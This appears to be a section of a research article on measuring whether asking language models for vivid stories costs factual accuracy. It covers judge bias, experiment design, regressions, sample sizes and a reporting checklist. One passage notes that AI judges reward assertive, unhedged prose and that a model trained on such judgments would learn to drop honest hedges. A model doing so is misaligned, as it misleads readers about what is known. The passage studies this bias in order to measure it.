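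*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that making one of two competing answers sound more assertive shifted the judge's verdicts by 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary judging prompt. The size of the shift depends heavily on how researchers set up the judge. One alternative procedure cut it to at most 2 points, while another increased it to between 8 and 14.

A judge with this preference would favour "a band struck up a march" over "perhaps musicians played" in a text about the Vasa, although only the hedged version matches what the museum knows. A model trained on such judgments would learn to leave out such hedges.

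The judges in *JudgeProfile* also tended to prefer texts with more qualifications and, less strongly, texts that admitted their limitations, so the preference isn't simply for bluster. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, judges rejected nearly all unsupported claims when asked whether they were true. A model that can be sceptical may not apply that scepticism when asked which story is better.

Most of this evidence is indirect, because the experiments varied how confident a text sounded, not whether its details were true. Chen and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is more direct, because the judge preferred R1's answers even though they were less accurate. But that preference could equally be due to clearer prose or to confident errors.

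Giving a judge the means to check facts helps less than it should. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges assessed whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also seen a false warning from a supposed expert, and it failed the agent anyway, giving a score of 0.70 while the other judge gave 0.99.

Using one judge for both scores can also hide a tradeoff. If the judge rates confident prose higher for accuracy as well as style, both scores can rise while actual accuracy falls. Xiao and colleagues used a single judge for both. They found that a general expert prompt added depth with no visible loss of accuracy. That may be right, but a judge with this bias would produce the same result.

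## How to test for the tradeoff and report it

Researchers could decide between the three explanations by asking the same models for plain and vivid accounts of the same real events, and then scoring both the writing and the claims in every text. All the methods for this already exist. The experiment would go like this:

1. Pick about 200 real events, some famous and some obscure, and have people compile a list of checkable facts about each one.
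2. Pick at least three sizes of model from each of three or more families. Two sizes can't show whether an improvement continues or levels off, as it did above 1.3 billion parameters when Lee and colleagues sampled for variety.
3. Ask every model for an account of every event with each of the four prompts below, in several wordings.
4. Collect at least two texts for each combination of model, prompt and event.
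5. Have one set of judges rate the writing and a different set check the claims, without telling either set which model or prompt produced a text.

For the Vasa, the prompts might be:

- Plain: a true account of the sinking in simple prose.
- Detailed: the same simple prose, with as many specific facts as possible.
- Story: a true account of the sinking, told as a gripping story.
- Careful story: the story prompt with an instruction to invent nothing, followed by a round of checking such as chain of verification.

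Every prompt has to say that the account must be true. Otherwise, a model that invents a scene may only be doing what the user asked. With nine models, 200 events and two texts per combination, the researchers would collect 14,400 texts. At 14 claims each, they would have about 200,000 claims to check, less than half as many as Hackenburg and colleagues checked.

Some models may ignore a prompt, and small ones may do so more often. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) excluded three of its 60 combinations of model and prompt because two small models mostly answered directly when told to reason step by step. A small model that ignores the request for a story will lose no accuracy, and anyone who looks only at accuracy will think it stays accurate when writing stories. The quality ratings would reveal the problem because they wouldn't rise.

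Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce random variation, because this can change the result. Suppose a model's chance of being right varies evenly between one third and 1 across a set of true/false questions. Its average score will be 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0, where it always gives its more likely answer. Temperature also affects how varied the prose is, so a study of writing quality should use the settings that people normally use.

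The choice of judges can matter more than the number of texts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured the sources of uncertainty in a safety test with three model judges. Overall differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each, halved the standard error at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and eight repeats raised the cost to 120 times the original but reduced the error by only another 5%.

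On exam questions with an answer key, by contrast, most of the variance came from the questions. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to find out where the uncertainty comes from before spending the rest of the budget.

### Fixing the length and the facts

A story and a plain account usually differ in length and content as well as style. To separate these, the researchers could run the experiment in four versions:

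- Open: the model decides how long the text is and what it covers.
- Fixed length: every text has to be about 200 words long.
- Fixed questions: the prompt lists what to cover, such as the date, the number of sails and where the king was, but doesn't give the answers.
- Fixed facts: the prompt gives the answers too, and tells the model to add nothing.

The explanations predict different results when we compare the story prompt with the plain one:

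| Version | If the tradeoff is built in | If extra claims cause the loss | If the loss depends on the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Story less accurate | Story less accurate, like a detailed plain text with similar claims | Story may be less accurate, but the careful story isn't |
| Fixed length | Most of the loss remains | Smaller loss, unless the story packs in more or rarer facts | Same as above |
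| Fixed questions | Loss remains | No loss | Same as above |
| Fixed facts | Some loss, from added or altered details | No loss | Same as above |

The version with fixed questions is the most informative because the model has to recall the same facts in both styles. If the story puts the king on the quay and the plain account correctly puts him in Prussia, the number of claims can't explain the error. The version with fixed facts is easier to score, but a model that copies the king's location from the prompt may still get it wrong when the prompt doesn't give it.

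Even with a fixed list of claims, a model may add details, so the judges should score the listed claims and the additions separately. If the story gets all the listed claims right but adds a false band, the error came from an extra claim. That error would still support the built-in view if the model invented the band for effect.

A loss of accuracy with fixed questions would rule out the claim-count view as a full explanation, but the loss might still be avoidable. The careful story tests whether it is. If that story is as accurate as the plain account and raters like it as much as the ordinary story, the loss depends on the method. If it is accurate but dull, the checking has only traded writing quality for accuracy. If every careful method fails, the built-in view becomes more plausible.

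More than one explanation could be right. For example, the story might lose ten points in the open version and three with fixed questions. Seven of the ten points would then come from the choice and number of claims, and the other three from something else.

### A regression for the effect of scale

A regression can combine the results from all the models. For the plain and story prompts, it could be

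A = β₀ + β₁S + β₂L + β₃SL + F + u + vS + wS + e

A is the accuracy of one text, in percent. The other terms mean the following:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ | Accuracy of a plain text from a 7-billion-parameter model in the reference family |
| β₁S | S is 1 for a story and 0 for a plain text, so β₁ is the effect of the story prompt at 7 billion parameters |
| β₂L | L is log₁₀(parameters / 7 billion), so β₂ is the gain in plain texts from a tenfold increase in size |
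| β₃SL | How much a tenfold increase in size changes the effect of the story prompt |
| F | How much more or less accurate a family is than the reference family at the same size |
| u | How easy or hard the event is |
| vS | How much more or less the story prompt affects accuracy for this event |
| wS | How much more or less the story prompt affects accuracy in this model than its size predicts |
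| e | Everything else, including chance |

If β₁ is negative and β₃ is positive, larger models lose fewer points when they write a story. The researchers should fit a second regression with the quality rating in place of A to see whether larger models gain more or less quality. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes a similar analysis of how model size and kind of prompt affect people's ratings. It includes a term for each rater because some people give higher scores than others.

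The terms u and v are *random effects*, which means that the regression treats the 200 events as a sample from a larger set. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a model's accuracy on all similar questions is more uncertain than its accuracy on a fixed list. A user who wants a history of a shipwreck outside the sample needs to know the accuracy on all similar questions.

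If the events fall into groups such as battles and shipwrecks, the regression needs a term for each event as well as one for each group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the term for the individual question captures most of the benefit of giving every model the same questions. A term for the group alone does little to improve comparisons between models.

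Having each model write several texts for the same task makes it possible to tell lasting differences from chance. If a model writes only one story about the Vasa and it is poor, nobody can tell whether the model is usually bad at that story or had one bad attempt. *DEPART* (2026) gives this reason for leaving out the interaction between model, test and language, since it had only one observation per combination.

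The term wS stops researchers from treating thousands of texts as thousands of independent tests of scale. With only nine models, the evidence about size comes from nine cases, however many texts each one writes, and one family with unusual post-training could produce the whole effect. Researchers can check for this by leaving out each family in turn. *PILAPS* (2026) did this with eight models, and the interaction it studied stayed between 0.38 and 0.61 whichever one was removed.

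Even a clear β₃ doesn't prove that size causes the difference. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) distinguishes the joint effect of two interventions from the effect of one intervention in different groups. Researchers control the prompt here, but developers choose each model's size and may also train larger models on more data. The regression can therefore show that a story prompt does less harm in larger models, but not that adding parameters would reduce the harm.

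### When points and ratios disagree

Here are invented results for a small model with 7 billion parameters and a large one with 70 billion:

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | False claims | Quality, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Plain | 80% | 20% | 3.0 |
| Small | Story | 70% | 30% | 3.6 |
| Large | Plain | 92% | 8% | 3.4 |
| Large | Story | 88% | 12% | 4.0 |

In the regression, β₀ is 80, β₁ is −10, β₂ is +12 and β₃ is +6. The predicted accuracy of the large model's story is therefore 80 − 10 + 12 + 6, or 88%.

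Both models gain 0.6 points of quality. Whether the large one pays less for them depends on the unit:

| Measure of the loss | Small model | Large model | Does scale ease the tradeoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points of accuracy | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| Percentage points per point of quality | 16.7 | 6.7 | Yes |
| Increase in the share of false claims | 50% | 50% | No |
| Fall in the odds that a claim is true | 42% | 36% | Slightly |

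The odds are the share of true claims divided by the share of false ones, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4 to 1. The table includes them because researchers often use logistic regression when each claim is either true or false, and the interaction term in that model compares changes in the odds. Switching from an ordinary regression to a logistic one could therefore make most of the effect of scale disappear, even with the same data.

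Whether two factors appear to interact can depend on whether their effects are measured as differences or as ratios. In an example from *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), one factor raises the risk of an outcome from 2% to 5% when the other factor is absent, and from 4% to 10% when it is present. The increase is 3 points in the first case and 6 in the second, but the risk is multiplied by 2.5 in both. VanderWeele and Knol note that if both factors affect an outcome, there must be an interaction in differences, in ratios or in both. Finding an interaction on only one of these measures is therefore not very informative, and they recommend examining both.

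The difference in percentage points usually matters more to a reader than the ratio. Asking for a story adds ten false claims per hundred with the small model and four with the large one. VanderWeele and Knol make the same argument about medicine. If a drug cures 3 extra people per hundred in one group and 6 in another, a doctor with only a hundred doses should give them to the second group, even if the ratios are equal.

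The ratio may be more useful for understanding how the error arises. In the example, asking for a story multiplies the error rate by 1.5 in both models, so the large model may lose less accuracy only because it made fewer errors to begin with. Scale would then have made the model more accurate without changing how it responds to a request for a story.

Some results don't depend on the choice of unit. If the story prompt lowers the small model's accuracy and raises the large one's, no rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can remove the interaction. But if it lowers accuracy in both models, a suitable rescaling can remove the interaction, as *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains for results whose lines don't cross on a graph.

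The quality scale has the same problem, since equal gains in points may not be equal gains in quality. A rise from 3.0 to 3.6 might mean more or less to readers than one from 3.4 to 4.0. Researchers can check this by having people compare pairs of texts directly and seeing whether they prefer the story equally often for both models.

### How many events an experiment needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ. It can be written as

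n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V/δ²

V is the variance, across questions, of the quantity the researchers measure. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap between two models takes 969 questions.

The formula also works for an interaction. For each event, subtract the large model's loss from the small model's. Suppose each model's loss varies from event to event with a standard deviation of 20 points, independently of the other's. This is plausible, because with 14 claims per text, chance alone would make the small model's loss vary by about 16 points. The variance of the difference is then 20² + 20², or 800, and the variance of the average loss is a quarter of that. The numbers of events are as follows:

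| What to detect | Size | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average loss in the two models | 7 points | 33 |
| The difference between their losses | 6 points | 175 |
| A difference half as large as the average loss | 3.5 points | 513 |

The last row needs 16 times as many events as the first, following the rule of thumb in the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction has twice the standard error of an average effect, so if it is also half as large, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making up that factor of four takes 16 times the sample.

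A small study can easily lead researchers to conclude wrongly that scale removes the tradeoff. With 50 events, they would probably find a significant loss in the small model, where detecting a 10-point loss takes 32 events, but not in the large model, where detecting a 4-point loss takes 197. A significant result in one model and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the two losses differ, which requires testing the difference directly.

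Writing more texts about each event helps, but less than adding events. In this example, writing four texts per combination instead of one would reduce the number of events needed from 175 to 88 but double the total number of texts, from 700 to about 1,400. That could still be worthwhile, since compiling a good list of facts about an obscure shipwreck may take more work than generating and checking a few extra stories.

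These numbers are minimums because they don't account for differences between judges or between models of the same size, which adding more events doesn't reduce. In two of Messing's applications, standard errors that left out such sources of variation were 53–70% too small. Analysts can also understate the standard error by counting the 14 claims in a story as 14 independent observations. When Miller accounted for related questions in a reading test, the standard error tripled.

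### Drawing the curve

Each prompt gives a model one point on a graph of accuracy against quality, and the tradeoff curve joins the best of these points. Suppose the careful story prompt gives the small model a quality of 3.5 and an accuracy of 78%. The model's curve is then at 80% up to a quality of 3.0, 78% up to 3.5 and 70% up to 3.6. Eight of the ten points of accuracy are lost as quality rises from 3.5 to 3.6, which comparing only the plain and story prompts would not show.

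To show how uncertain the curve is, researchers can use the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw 200 events at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the texts about each event together, and recalculate the curve.
3. Repeat this a thousand times, and shade the range that contains the middle 95% of the curves at each level of quality.

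Keeping texts about the same event together matters because they tend to share errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes the same precaution for paraphrases of one question. To compare two models, researchers should calculate both curves from the same draw and shade a band for the difference between them, because two separate bands can overlap even when one model is reliably better.

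The curve will also tend to be slightly too high, because the prompt that scores best often does so partly by luck. This bias grows with the number of prompts tried, so a model tested with twenty prompts will have an unfair advantage over one tested with four. Researchers can avoid this by using the same prompts for every model, choosing the best ones on half of the events, and measuring accuracy on the other half.

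### Why one combined score isn't enough

Combining quality and accuracy into a single score can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose a leaderboard converts the quality ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them with accuracy. The small model's plain text has an accuracy of 80 and a quality rating of 50, so it scores 65. Its story has an accuracy of 70 and a quality rating of 65, so it scores 67.5. The story scores higher even though 30% of its claims are false, compared with 20% for the plain text. If accuracy counts for three quarters of the score instead, the plain text scores higher, at 72.5 compared with 68.8.

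Both weightings are reasonable, since a novelist and a medical editor have different needs. But a reader who sees only the total can't apply a different weighting. A score that gives no credit to any text with a false claim, like the strict version of CREATE, also uses a weighting, with a very large penalty for errors.

Scoring each quality separately is better than asking a judge for one overall verdict, because nobody knows what weights the judge applies. Wadhwa and colleagues scored accuracy, specificity and variety separately and combined the scores with a formula. They found that the resulting rankings of models stayed stable across judges, while rankings from a single overall creativity score were less stable.

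### Refusals and omissions

A refusal contains no claims, so its precision is undefined (0/0). Researchers can leave it out, count it as perfect or count it as a failure, and their choice can create an apparent tradeoff. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on 70 familiar events and 50% accurate on 30 obscure ones, whatever the style, but it refuses to write plain accounts of the obscure events and writes stories about all 100. If researchers leave out the refusals, its average precision is 90% for plain accounts and 78% for stories.

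Researchers should report how often each model refuses under each prompt, and compare its accuracy between the two prompts using only the events it wrote about under both. They should also report the average number of true and false claims per request, counting a refusal as zero of each. Readers can then see that the stories in the example contain more errors and more information.

A model can also abstain by leaving out a single detail. In the version with fixed questions, judges can mark each answer as true, false or missing. An account with ten true answers and four missing is better than one with ten true and four false, but counting only true answers would give them the same score. A hedged claim such as "perhaps musicians played" shouldn't count as an error if nobody knows whether they did.

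### Testing the measurements

Checkers may reject more true claims in stories, so people should label a sample of claims from every combination of model and prompt. Godbole and Jia recommend validating a checker on claims from two systems before concluding that one hallucinates less than the other. They also found that correcting scores with estimated error rates can make the scores less accurate. When they estimated the rates from the most accurate system, which made few errors to learn from, the average error in the other systems' scores on one set of news summaries rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Adjusting the checker's threshold for accepting a claim reduced the average error to 2.3 points.

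The large model's plain texts would have the same problem. Only about 8 in 100 of their claims are false, so a sample of 100 would contain too few errors to estimate reliably how often the checker misses them. The researchers would need to draw a larger sample or add known errors.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes three further checks that would suit this experiment:

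- Compare two batches of texts from the same model and prompt. If the method finds a difference more often than chance allows, something is wrong with it.
- Create a difference of known size. For example, replace one true claim in ten with a false one and see how far the score falls. With a checker that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 20% of false ones, it should fall by about 7.5 points instead of 10.
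- Decide in advance how small a loss would count as none, such as 2 points. A study can then conclude that a prompt is harmless if the whole interval for the loss lies within that limit. A non-significant result alone might only mean that the study was too small.

### A reporting checklist

Anyone who reports a quality–accuracy tradeoff, or its absence, should give:

- the full text of every prompt, including system prompts and the instructions to the judges
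- the exact version of each model and judge, with the date of the test, the model's size if known and the kind of post-training
- the decoding settings, any limits on length or reasoning, and whether the model could search the web
- the number of events, how the researchers chose them, and the number of texts per combination
- any combinations they left out, and why
- the average length and number of claims under each prompt, with false claims separate from those that the checker couldn't verify
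- the rate of refusals and, where there is a list of questions, of missing answers
- the share of true claims that the checker rejects and of false claims that it accepts, measured separately for plain texts and stories
- how well the quality judges agree with human readers and with one another
- both scores for every combination of model and prompt, so that readers can calculate differences and ratios themselves
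- the effect of scale in percentage points and as a ratio of error rates
- a 95% interval for every score and every difference, and whether it allows for variation between events, judges and models

Most of this fits in one table and an appendix, and software can do much of the arithmetic. For example, *evalci* (2026) presents a Python library for comparing models on the same questions when each model answers several times.
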